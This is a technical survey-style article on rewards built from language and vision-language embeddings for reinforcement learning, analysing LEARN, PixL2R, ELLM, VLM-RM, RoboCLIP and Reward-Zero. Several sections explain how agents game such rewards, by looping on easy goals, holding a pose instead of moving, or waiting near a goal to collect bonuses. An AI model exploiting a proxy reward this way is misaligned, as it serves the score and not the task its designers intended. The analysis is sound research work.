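A vector of action counts doesn't record the order of the actions. Ten presses of "left" followed by ten of "down" produce the same vector as the same presses in reverse order, although only the first sequence follows the instruction to go left and then down the ladder.

The action-frequency vector also contains nothing about the agent's surroundings. An agent that presses "down" on a bare floor gets the same vector as one that climbs down a ladder, so LEARN may reward it for standing still. An instruction like "Avoid the skulls" can't be reliably translated into button frequencies. Goyal and colleagues think the method worked anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction, so the right buttons usually imply the right object.

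The signal also weakens as the episode goes on. After 200 steps, one more action changes any entry of the vector by at most about 0.005, no matter what the action achieves in the game.

*PixL2R*, a workshop paper by Goyal, Niekum and Mooney that followed LEARN, describes a setting where action counts fail altogether. A robot arm has to operate one of several objects on a table, and the objects are in different places each time. The movement that turns a faucet in one scene may push a coffee machine's button in the next, so no fixed link between movements and words can hold across scenes.

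### Replacing actions with pixels

PixL2R therefore replaces the action counts with images from three cameras. One network encodes each camera's images, and a recurrent network combines the results over time. Another recurrent network encodes the description. As in LEARN, the last layers learn to compare the two encodings, but they output a single relatedness score between −1 and 1.

During training, the network receives the first l frames of an L-frame video of a completed task. The target score is l/L for the right description and −l/L for a wrong one. Halfway through a video of the arm turning a faucet, the target is 0.5 for "turn the faucet" and −0.5 for a sentence about the coffee machine. PixL2R is therefore an early example of a network trained to measure progress. The target equates progress with elapsed time, which is crude because an arm may spend half the video just approaching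 the object.

Where a scene had several objects, the researchers took the wrong description from a task involving one of the other objects, so that the network had to identify which object the arm was using. If most of the wrong descriptions had named objects that weren't in the scene, the network could have scored well by detecting only whether the named object was present.

*PixL2R* (2020), the longer version of the paper, reports experiments on 13 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with 520 written descriptions. The researchers first compared sparse rewards with Meta-World's hand-written dense rewards in 39 test scenes, and kept the 16 where the dense rewards led to significantly more successes. In these scenes, adding PixL2R's score as a potential-based shaping reward improved on the sparse reward alone. Adding it to the hand-written reward raised the average number of successful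 episodes from 79.4 to 126.9, which suggests that the hand-written rewards had room for improvement. The selection is reasonable, but both gains come from scenes where a dense reward already helped.

The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time, with the hand-written reward in place throughout:

| Version | Mean successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward only | 79.4 |
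| With full PixL2R | 126.9 |
| Only the latest frame instead of the whole sequence | 133.5 |
| Word order ignored | 138.3 |
| Frame order ignored | 78.4 |
| One camera instead of three | 100.4 |
| Trained to classify as related or unrelated | 102.0 |

The latest frame did as well as the full sequence. In tasks like these, a single image shows how far the arm has got, and later methods based on CLIP rely on the same assumption. Averaging all the frames without regard to order removed the benefit, since the average does not show which way the arm is moving. Word order made no difference. The descriptions contained only 264 different words, and recognizing "faucet" or "window" was often enough to identify the task, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the network can interpret sentences.

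LEARN and PixL2R also need paired examples of behaviour and language from the environment where the agent will learn. Someone setting up either one for a new game or robot has to record behaviour, pay people to describe it and train a network before reinforcement learning begins. A pretrained sentence encoder avoids most of this work if the experience is already in words.

### Describing each step in words

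*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses a captioner, which is a program or network, to describe an agent's experience in words. Its method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), is meant to teach an agent useful skills before it has a task. A large language model (LLM), a network trained to write text, proposes the goals.

1. One captioner describes the current situation, for example "You see water, grass, cow, and diamond."
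2. The LLM receives this description with a list of possible verbs and suggests goals, such as "drink water" and "attack cow".
3. The program removes any goals that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes what has just happened.
5. A Sentence-BERT model embeds this caption and each remaining goal, and the program computes the cosines.

If c is the caption, g₁ to g_k are the goals, E is the encoder and T is a threshold, the reward is

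r = maxᵢ cos(E(c), E(gᵢ)) if this maximum is above T, and 0 otherwise.

Taking the maximum means the agent needs to achieve only one of the suggestions. The threshold matters because two short phrases about the same game have some similarity even when they describe different things.

ELLM uses the score itself as the reward. In the three-state example, an agent under this rule got more reward by looping than by finishing. ELLM prevents this by removing each goal once the agent achieves it, so the agent is rewarded for a goal only once per episode and can't keep collecting reward by attacking the same cow. When Du and colleagues turned this filter off, the agents learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else.

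### Crafter and Housekeep

The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. ELLM agents unlocked about six different achievements per episode without any reward from the game itself. Agents that received exact rewards for sensible goals unlocked about nine. Three methods that reward novelty, whether or not the new behaviour is useful, unlocked fewer than three.

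Du and colleagues had modified Crafter in ways that matter for this comparison. The original game has a single action, "do", which attacks a zombie or eats a plant depending on what the agent is facing. They replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a furnace. A language model's common sense helps much more in such a game. They also made fights easier and halved the wood needed for a table, but undoing these two simplifications did not change the ranking of the methods.

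Even so, the researchers judged only about 65% of the LLM's suggestions sensible and achievable. Among the goals that brought the agent a reward, about a third made no practical sense, such as mining grass. Omissions were a more lasting problem because the LLM never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never received a reward for it.

The pretrained agents then helped new agents learn seven specific tasks by supplying half of the actions the new agents would otherwise have chosen at random. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven. Training the pretrained agents further on the tasks worked badly for every method. Early in this training, the agents often forgot even how to move around, perhaps because rewards had become much rarer.

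Housekeep, the second environment, is a simulated home in which a robot returns misplaced objects to sensible places. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each, and asked the LLM a yes-or-no question about every pairing of an object with a place. ELLM led to more correct placements than the other methods in three of the four rooms. The robot did best in the two rooms where the LLM had recognized over 85% of the correct placements; in the other two, the LLM had recognized 50% and 67%. Some of the LLM's errors are debatable. For example, it suggested putting a vase on the living room table, which the benchmark counts as wrong but is arguably sensible.

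### Where the captions came from

In the main experiments, the captions came from the simulator. Crafter's internal map supplied the list of visible objects, and the description of each step was the name of the action, such as "eat cow". The prompt led the LLM to write its goals in the same form, so when the agent did what the LLM had suggested, the encoder was often comparing two identical phrases. An ordinary text match would probably have done nearly as well. The Crafter result is good evidence for using goals suggested by an LLM, but much weaker evidence that embeddings can recognize an achievement from a free description.

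Du and colleagues tested this more directly in a further Crafter experiment. They trained a captioner on 847 human-written descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. The captioner takes CLIP embeddings of the images before and after a step, plus changes in the inventory and in which objects are visible, and produces sentences like "You built a sword out of wood." Because these sentences are more varied than phrases like "make wood sword", the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

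On average, the reward missed 11% of real achievements. It missed "chop grass" every time, because the people who wrote the training captions described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action. False positives were more common, because the encoder could not separate different events that people describe in similar words. An agent that chopped a tree was also likely to receive the reward for chopping grass, and achievements that shared words such as "wood", "stone" or "collect" were often confused.

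ELLM's performance fell with the learned captioner but remained fairly good. However, the simulator still supplied part of the captioner's input, and the program used the captioner only for steps on which the action had succeeded, so a failed attempt could not earn a reward. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that, in other environments, both PixL2R and a variant of ELLM with preset instructions did worse than exploration bonuses that use no language.

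### Comparing text with text

Captions let people read the evidence for a reward. Du and colleagues could trace the missing reward for "chop grass" to the wording of the captions, whereas a low score from an image embedding doesn't come with an explanation. The caption and the goal also go through the same encoder, so computing the reward doesn't require aligning image and text embeddings.

Recent work on training language models uses the same comparison, with the model that writes the text as the agent and the similarity between its answer and a reference answer as the reward. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical school entrance questions. Explanations of any kind had similar embeddings, so the raw cosine was always high. The researchers subtracted each explanation's similarity to an average explanation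 from the raw cosine and multiplied the difference by 4, which spread the rewards over the range from 0 to 1. LLM judges preferred the resulting explanations to those of a model trained on word overlap.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similarity threshold τ to train a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. The reward is 0 if the similarity s is at or below τ and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if it is higher, so it still runs from 0 to 1. They also had to add a check on the script, because the encoder handles both languages and the model had begun to mix them. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines Sentence-BERT similarity with two other checks and gives a reward of +1 or −1 depending on a threshold that rises during training.

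Similarity can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained models using BERTScore as the reward, which compares two texts through the embeddings of their word pieces. For the larger of two models, the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least 4 out of 5 fell from 53% to 48% after training. Using a small scorer trained on human ratings as the reward instead raised the share to 71%.

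A reward based on captions also misses anything the captioner leaves out, because the encoder receives only the caption. Crafter's captioner could not express that two plants stood in a row, so ELLM could not have taught an agent to plant them that way. A caption such as "a robot arm is pulling a drawer" could stay the same as the cabinet drawer opens, so the progress signal would not change.

A captioner can also invent details. If it describes a half-open drawer as fully open, the encoder will correctly match the caption closely to the goal, and the agent will be rewarded for something that has not happened. Zhang and colleagues mention "goal-echo bias" as a risk of captioning, presumably meaning captions that repeat the goal whether or not the agent has reached it. In their tests for Reward-Zero, captioning tracked progress slightly less accurately than CLIP applied directly to the images,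 and took about 2 seconds per frame, compared with 5 milliseconds for CLIP. At those speeds, scoring the 500,000 steps of one LEARN training run in sequence would take more than 11 days with captions and about 42 minutes with CLIP.

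## Scoring camera images against a task description

With CLIP, a program can skip the caption and use the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current camera image and the goal text as the reward. This needs no examples from the new environment if CLIP's embeddings already separate success from failure.

*Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) used the plain dot product of CLIP's image and text embeddings as the reward for a PPO agent. The agent learned to balance a double inverted pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, slightly better than an agent trained with the simulator's own reward. The researchers suspect that the simulator's reward was poorly tuned for learning from images. The dot product failed on three robot-arm tasks: pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing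 a yellow block to the right of a red one. For a text about a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects approached each other, then dropped in the image where they were closest. CLIP's embeddings reflected which objects were present but not how they were arranged.

The researchers therefore trained CLIP further, on captions that a program generated automatically:

1. The arm moves at random while cameras record images.
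2. For each object the user might mention, such as "red block", a method called Grad-CAM finds the part of the image that contributes most to CLIP's match with that phrase. This gives the object's position in pixels.
3. Simple rules turn positions into sentences. If the yellow block is just above the red one and roughly in line with it, the caption is that the yellow block is on top of the red block.
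4. CLIP trains on these images and captions in the same way as in its original training.

Even then, a yes-or-no reward worked better than the raw dot product. It is 1 if the goal text matches the image better than the alternative texts do, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, agents did as well on all three tasks as agents rewarded using the objects' true positions. But the choice of goals is narrower, because the user has to list the objects in advance and the rules cover only nine spatial relations, some of which need a second camera.

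### Unmodified CLIP as the only reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, left out the extra training. Their method, VLM-RM, uses CLIP as published, and the agent receives no other reward:

R(s) = cos( CLIP_text(l), CLIP_image(ψ(s)) )

Here l is the goal text and ψ(s) is the rendered image of state s. The text describes an end state, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

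A large image encoder is slow if it processes one image at a time. VLM-RM avoids this by using soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, so the reward for each step can be computed later.

1. The text encoder embeds the goal text once.
2. The agent acts, and the program stores each step without a reward.
3. When enough steps have accumulated, CLIP encodes their images as a batch (3,200 at a time in the main experiments) and the program computes the cosines.
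4. The program moves the steps, now with rewards, to the replay buffer, the store from which SAC draws its training examples.
5. SAC updates the policy, and the agent continues.

### Goal-baseline regularization

An image embedding also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional correction that needs one more sentence, a baseline text describing the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task it is "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal text, the baseline text and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The corrected reward is

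R(s) = 1 − ½‖α proj_L s + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj_L s is the point on the line closest to s, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, the projection disappears and the formula gives the cosine again:

1 − ½‖s − g‖² = 1 − ½(1 + 1 − 2 s·g) = s·g

For other values of α, it helps to split s into its projection p and a remainder o, which is perpendicular to the line. The vector inside the norm becomes p − g + (1 − α)o. Since p − g runs along the line and o is at a right angle to it, Pythagoras' theorem gives

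R(s) = 1 − ½‖p − g‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖o‖²

Raising α reduces the influence of o, and at α = 1 only the position of p on the line matters. If p lies a fraction t of the way from b to g, then

t = ½ + (s·g − s·b) / (2 − 2 b·g)

The full correction therefore scores an image by how much better it matches the goal text than the baseline text. Anything that raises both similarities equally, such as a clear view of the robot, cancels out. The table shows two invented images for a case where the goal and baseline texts have a similarity of 0.8 to each other.

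| Image | Similarity to goal text | Similarity to baseline text | R at α = 0 | R at α = 0.5 | R at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing robot, plain background | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.260 | 0.774 | 0.945 |
| Kneeling robot, cluttered background | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.250 | 0.785 | 0.964 |

The plain cosine similarity is higher for the standing robot because the cluttered background in the kneeling robot's image lowers that image's match with both texts. With either level of correction, the kneeling robot scores higher.

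The projection can also discard useful information, since two short sentences may not capture every relevant difference between a standing and a kneeling robot, so Rocamonde and colleagues tune α. They found that most intermediate values gave a better reward than 0 or 1. In Reward-Zero, Zhang and colleagues use the episode's first image as the baseline instead of a sentence.

### Simple control tasks

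Rocamonde and colleagues first tried VLM-RM on two standard problems. In one of them, CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The CLIP score peaked when the pole was vertical and fell as it tilted to either side, with or without the correction, and agents learned the task.

Mountain Car was harder. The score was correctly highest near the top of the hill, but it rose and fell irregularly on the way up, and no agent learned the task. The standard game shows a few plain shapes, which look little like the photographs in CLIP's training data, so the researchers gave the mountain and the car realistic textures. With these textures and a strong correction, the score followed the slope of the hill, and agents succeeded every time for most values of α.

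### The humanoid experiments

The main experiments used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, most of which would be hard to describe in reward code. Each agent trained for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, with α = 0. The researchers used the first goal texts they thought of.

| Pose | Goal text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
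| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

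An episode counts as a success if the robot holds the pose for at least half of its steps. One of the researchers judged 100 episodes per pose, all from the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. A 100% success rate therefore means that the selected policy was reliable, but the other three runs may have been worse. The selection is fair because it uses only the CLIP reward, which anyone applying the method would also have.

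Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the robot's feet are round. The other two weak results probably come from CLIP. A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and the researchers suspect the embeddings do not separate the two well enough. More work on the goal texts and training settings brought no major improvement.

### Rendering and encoder size

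The five successes depended on two choices that have nothing to do with the goal text. One was the appearance of the simulation. The researchers had given the robot and its surroundings more realistic colours, and had replaced a camera that follows the robot with a fixed one, angled slightly downwards. For kneeling, they measured what each change contributed:

| Colours and textures | Camera | Success rate |
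|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
| Realistic | Fixed | 100% |

The other choice was the encoder. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel using four versions of CLIP (from smallest to largest, RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14). The success rate was 100% with the largest and 0% with the other three, even though ViT-H-14 has almost a billion parameters. This comparison covers one pose and two training runs per encoder, so it does not show how large an encoder other tasks need.

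### Measuring a reward without training an agent

Training and judging an agent for every encoder is expensive. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also compared the rewards directly, using a measure from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) between two reward functions ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. Its calculation has two steps. A program first replaces each reward R with a version C that shaping cannot change. Let M(x) be the average of R over moves from state x to a random state by a random action, and let M̄ be the average of M over random states. Then

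C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄

If someone adds a potential-based shaping reward to R, the three terms after R together change by exactly the opposite amount, so C stays the same. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a sample of steps:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Positive scaling does not change the correlation, so it does not change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites.

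The calculation is simpler with CLIP because the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, so the first step just subtracts a constant. That leaves the correlation between CLIP's scores for a set of images and a person's labels, which are 1 for images that show the goal and 0 for the rest. Subtracting a constant requires no unrealistic combinations of states, so it also avoids the objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that the first step can evaluate a learned reward outside the data it was trained on.

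A score that tracks progress well can have a higher distance to such labels than one that doesn't. For example, four successive images of the drawer opening might score 0.20, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29, with only the last showing it fully open. The scores rise with each image, but their correlation with the labels 0, 0, 0, 1 is 0.77, so the distance is 0.34. A score that stayed at 0.20 until the drawer was fully open and then rose would have a distance of 0, but it would give a learning agent no guidance along the way.

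For kneeling, the EPIC distance fell steadily as the encoder grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. The success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest encoders. EPIC ranked the encoders sensibly but did not predict where the jump would occur, probably because the distance averages over a fixed set of images, whereas a learning agent seeks out the states with the highest scores. The images also came from an agent trained with the largest encoder, so they may not include the poses that a smaller encoder wrongly scores highly.

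Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. With the humanoid's γ of 0.95, the return from a 0/1 reward is at most 20. If half the sampled images show the goal and the distance is 0.4, the bound on the loss is at least 90. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at distances like these, and the support for using EPIC is empirical.

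### Does the correction help agents learn?

In the kneeling task, goal-baseline regularization reduced the EPIC distance for every encoder, especially the smaller ones. It could not raise the success rate with the largest encoder, which was already 100%. The three poses on which the agents had done poorly left more room for improvement, and in an appendix Rocamonde and colleagues report trying α = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on them. The results at 0.2 were about the same as without regularization, and higher values gave worse results. The researchers suggest that large encoders benefit less, or that the reward improved too little to affect the agents. Checking this would have taken more human evaluation than they had the resources for.

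Even with the correction, CLIP also failed in a setting that looks little like photographs. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested this combination in MiniGrid, a set of puzzles on a flat grid where the agent is a red triangle and a door is a coloured outline. The agents made no progress on any of the tasks tested, even though the goal texts explained these symbols.

Extra training may help more than a projection. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a small set of added weights in the image encoder while the agent learns, without using the true reward. In some environments, it trains the encoder to give equivalent images equal scores, such as a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left and one leaning 15 degrees to the right. In others, it trains the encoder to make changes in the score proportional to changes in the state. In all four environments,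 agents learned faster with the adjusted encoder than with the unadjusted one or with goal-baseline regularization. The EPIC distance fell from 0.43 to 0.28 in CartPole, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target.

However, the researchers had first trained these encoders on the true reward until they could partly solve each task, which someone starting with only a goal text cannot do. The method can smooth a roughly correct score, but they found that it could not help when the original score was fundamentally wrong. CLIP's problem with crossed arms is different from that of a roughly correct score that needs smoothing.

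### Scoring a whole video once

A still image of a half-closed drawer does not show whether the drawer is opening or closing. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the goal text with a video of the whole episode, so the text can describe an action, such as "robot closing green drawer". It uses S3D, a pair of video and text encoders trained on clips of people performing everyday activities. The program records 128 frames and embeds 32 of them as a single vector. The agent's reward is the dot product of the video and text embeddings at the last step, and 0 at every earlier step.

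Sontakke and colleagues tested this on three Meta-World tasks: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. Before any training on the true reward, RoboCLIP agents scored more than twice as high on it as agents trained with two imitation methods, each given one demonstration. On harder tasks, such as opening a faucet, the arm sometimes reached the object but did not finish the task. Further training on a single robot demonstration fixed this.

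Each episode gets a single score, so if the arm closes the drawer and then moves away, the reward does not indicate which of the 128 steps were useful. This brings back much of the difficulty of a sparse reward, although even an unsuccessful episode gets a graded score, which gives the agent something to improve on. The researchers also chose when to stop training by looking at the true reward, which would not be available on a real robot without someone watching.

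Agents learned almost nothing useful when Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP and scored only the last image of each episode. They attribute this to the lack of information about motion, and they may be right. But the two models also differ in their training data, and results in VLM-RM depended heavily on the size of the encoder and the look of the simulation, so the experiment does not separate these causes.

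### Turning similarity into a yes or no

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, go back to single images but do not pay the cosine itself. They compare the goal text l with a set of other goals from the same environment, and convert the cosines into a probability:

p = exp(c_l/τ) / Σ exp(c_l'/τ)

Here c_l is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the goal text, the sum runs over every text in the set, including the goal, and τ is a temperature like the one in CLIP's training. If p exceeds a threshold β, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives 0.

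This works despite the narrow range of CLIP's scores because only the differences between the texts' scores matter. Suppose τ is 0.01, β is 0.9, and an image of the drawer has cosines of 0.29 with "open drawer", 0.25 with "closed drawer" and 0.22 with "open door". Then p is about 0.98, which is above β, so the agent gets the reward. If the cosine with "open drawer" were only 0.26, p would be about 0.72 and the reward would be 0. The choice of alternatives matters for the same reason, since 0.26 would also earn the reward if "closed drawer" were not in the set. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from goals they knew to be achievable and kept them fixed during training.

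The researchers trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent finds, lifts and moves objects, and in AndroidEnv, where it opens apps on an emulated phone. A single agent learned to follow many different goal texts. The researchers compared encoders with between 200 million and 1.4 billion parameters, first on a fixed set of recorded Playhouse episodes. Larger encoders gave better combinations of precision (the share of rewards that were deserved) and recall (the share of real successes that earned a reward). Agents trained with larger encoders also did better on goals held out from training. The agents improved along with the reward model, without the sudden jump that Rocamonde and colleagues saw for kneeling.

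In AndroidEnv, agents did better when the goal described the end state ("Screenshot of [TASK] on Android") than when it was a command ("Open [TASK]"), probably because captions on the internet usually describe what a picture shows.

Baumli and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward in ways that do not serve the task. The true reward never fell while the CLIP reward rose within their training budget. The CLIP reward did stay above the true reward throughout, so the agents were collecting some false positives. Longer training, or an agent better at finding these errors, might have given a different result. Ending the episode at the first reward also limits the damage, since an agent can collect at most one false positive per episode.

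### Holding a pose and finishing a task

VLM-RM uses the raw cosine similarity as the reward at every step, which suits its humanoid tasks unusually well. Each episode lasts 100 steps whatever the robot does, so ignoring discounting, the return is 100 times the average score. The best policy is therefore to get into the pose quickly and stay there, which is also what the human judge was looking for.

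Movement is harder to reward this way. Running alternates between several poses, and an agent can get a higher reward by holding the one that best matches the word "running" than by actually running. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added image–text similarity to the existing task rewards of a simulated humanoid. On three of four movement tasks, the agents did much worse than with the task reward alone. In running, the average return fell from 648 to 15 out of a possible 1,000. On five posture tasks, similarity helped with standing and two kinds of balancing but hurt in both sitting tasks, so the approach can also fail when the goal is a static pose. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VLM-RM because it used ViT-H-14, the encoder that had failed at kneeling, and estimated most of the scores with a second network. The paper's own method compares videos from several viewpoints with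 the text, and reduces the influence of the similarity as the agent's behaviour approaches its best episodes so far. It raised the return in running to 749.

If the episode ends on success, the agent can again earn more by leaving the drawer two thirds open. With γ = 0.95, holding it there indefinitely at a score of 0.26 yields 0.26/0.05 = 5.2, while opening it fully yields 0.29 once. The rule for ending an episode can also make a poor reward look good. In standard CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent given any positive reward learns to keep it up. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule to make sure their agents were learning from CLIP. In Mountain Car, they had the car stay at the goal once it arrived and keep collecting the score there. The same change would make fully opening the drawer yield 0.29/0.05 = 5.8. That is better than 5.2, but an error of 0.03 in the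 score could erase the difference.

Hand-written rewards involve the same choice. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses two setups for a robot arm reaching for a target. One rewards closeness over episodes of a fixed 1,000 steps. The other gives a reward of −1 per step and ends the episode once the fingertip has reached the target and almost stopped, so the arm loses less reward by finishing sooner. Subtracting 1 from every cosine would make the similarity reward negative too, but the agent would then also gain from any failure that ended the episode early.

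Another remedy is to stop rewarding the agent for states it has already reached. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) trains agents in Minecraft with MineCLIP, a model that compares videos of the game with text. The agent receives a similarity reward only when the similarity score reaches a new high for the episode, so it gains nothing by waiting near the goal. It also receives a reward of 1 for obtaining the item it needs. But the reward for each new high is based on the score itself, not on the increase, so an agent can collect more reward by improving in many small steps than in one large one.

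## Reward-Zero, a progress reward built from embeddings

Zhang and colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology and Purdue University published Reward-Zero in March 2026. The method adds a similarity score to a task's existing reward. "Zero" refers to the absence of hand-written rewards. To move to a new task, a user should only have to write a new goal text, such as "The red cube is stacked on the green cube" in place of "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

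The full reward is

R = r_base + β · σ(Φ) · (1 + ΔΦ)

The potential Φ should rise as the scene gets closer to the goal. The base reward r_base is either Φ itself or its change since the previous step, Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁. The rest is a completion bonus. The weight β sets its size, the function σ switches it on gradually as Φ rises, and ΔΦ makes the bonus slightly larger when Φ has just increased.

### Captions or images

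The potential comes in two versions. The caption-based one is the cosine between the embeddings of a VLM's caption and the goal text:

Φ(s) = cos(e_state, e_goal)

A short caption such as "robot arm near cup" fits many different scenes, so Zhang and colleagues prompt the VLM to include the positions of objects, the state of the gripper and the current action. A language model also expands the goal text with the expected final arrangement and the success criteria. Zhang and colleagues expect the longer texts to have more distinctive embeddings, but they report no comparison with short ones.

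The other version uses CLIP and needs no captions:

Φ(s) = 0.7 · sim(image, goal text) − 0.3 · sim(image, first image)

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two CLIP embeddings, and the first image is the camera's view at the start of the episode. The encoder is ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues chose this potential for all their training experiments.

The term with the first image lowers the potential of any scene that still looks like the start. Unlike the baseline text in VLM-RM, the first image contains the scene's actual background. However, the term also rewards any visible change, even one unrelated to the goal.

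An example shows how much this matters. The paper doesn't report typical cosines, so the similarities below are illustrative.

| Image | Similarity to goal text | Similarity to first image | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed, start of episode | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.154 − 0.300 = −0.146 |
| Drawer fully open | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.189 − 0.270 = −0.081 |
| Drawer closed, arm blocking the view | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.147 − 0.240 = −0.093 |

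Opening the drawer raises Φ by 0.065, of which 0.035 comes from matching the text better and 0.030 from looking less like the first image. The first image has the smaller weight, but it accounts for almost half of the rise because the similarity to it changes twice as much as the similarity to the text. In the last row, the robot has only moved its arm in front of the camera. The match with the text gets slightly worse, but Φ still rises by 0.053, about four fifths as much as when the drawer opens.

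### A threshold that suits captions

The function that switches on the completion bonus is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(Φ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(Φ − τ)))

It equals 0.5 when Φ reaches the threshold τ, and k sets how steeply it rises. The defaults are k = 10, τ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues want the bonus to stay near zero while the robot is far from the goal, so that it doesn't interfere with exploration, and then grow smoothly. They call this an automatic curriculum, in which the base reward guides the robot early on and the bonus takes over near the end.

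These values are reasonable for comparing two texts. If the similarity between caption and goal rises from 0.45 to 0.80, σ rises from 0.08 to 0.73. But with the CLIP potential in the example, σ rises only from 0.0002 to 0.0004. The bonus for a fully open drawer is then about 0.0002 per step, some 300 times smaller than the total rise in Φ, and the curriculum never reaches its later stage.

A better image would not solve this, because the CLIP cosines that Hessel and colleagues reported for images and captions went up to only about 0.4, where the text term contributes 0.28. For Φ to reach 0.7, an image would need, for instance, a cosine of 1 with the goal text and 0 with the first image. The paper introduces τ = 0.7 with the caption-based potential and mentions no new value for CLIP.

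It does advise setting τ below the potential expected at completion, which in the example would mean a negative threshold. But changing τ alone would not be enough, because k = 10 is too gentle for such a narrow range:

| Setting | σ with the drawer closed | σ with the drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.7, k = 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| τ = −0.1, k = 10 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| τ = −0.1, k = 100 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

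In the middle row, the robot receives more than a third of the bonus before it has done anything. Only the values in the last row work as intended, and someone would have to find such values for each task, camera and encoder. That would bring back some of the manual work Reward-Zero is meant to remove.

The last part of the formula, ΔΦ = max(0, Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), counts increases in the potential and ignores decreases. Zhang and colleagues added it to keep the robot moving near the end of the task, when other progress rewards can become weak. Its effect is small, because even if Φ rose by the full 0.065 in a single step, the bonus would be only 6.5% larger.

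They also describe the reward as continuous and differentiable everywhere, and consider this essential for stable training. Strictly, the max function is not differentiable where the change in Φ is zero. This hardly matters for PPO, which uses only the reward's value and never computes its derivative.

### Waiting near the goal

The completion bonus is not potential-based, so later steps do not cancel it. It is positive at every step, and the robot keeps receiving it as long as Φ stays high.

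Suppose a caption-based potential has reached τ = 0.7 with the drawer nearly open. Then σ is 0.5, and with β = 0.5 the bonus is 0.25 per step. If the robot stays there for 100 steps with γ = 0.99, it collects

0.25 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 16

If fully opening the drawer gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, finishing immediately earns less than 3, even with the bonus and base reward for the last step, so waiting earns far more. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the reward for waiting to about 3.2, which is still more than the task reward. If the base reward is Φ, waiting earns another 0.7 per step.

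With the CLIP potential and the default threshold, the bonus adds up to only about 0.013 over the same 100 steps. It is harmless because it is too small to have much effect, and a better choice of τ and k would bring the problem back.

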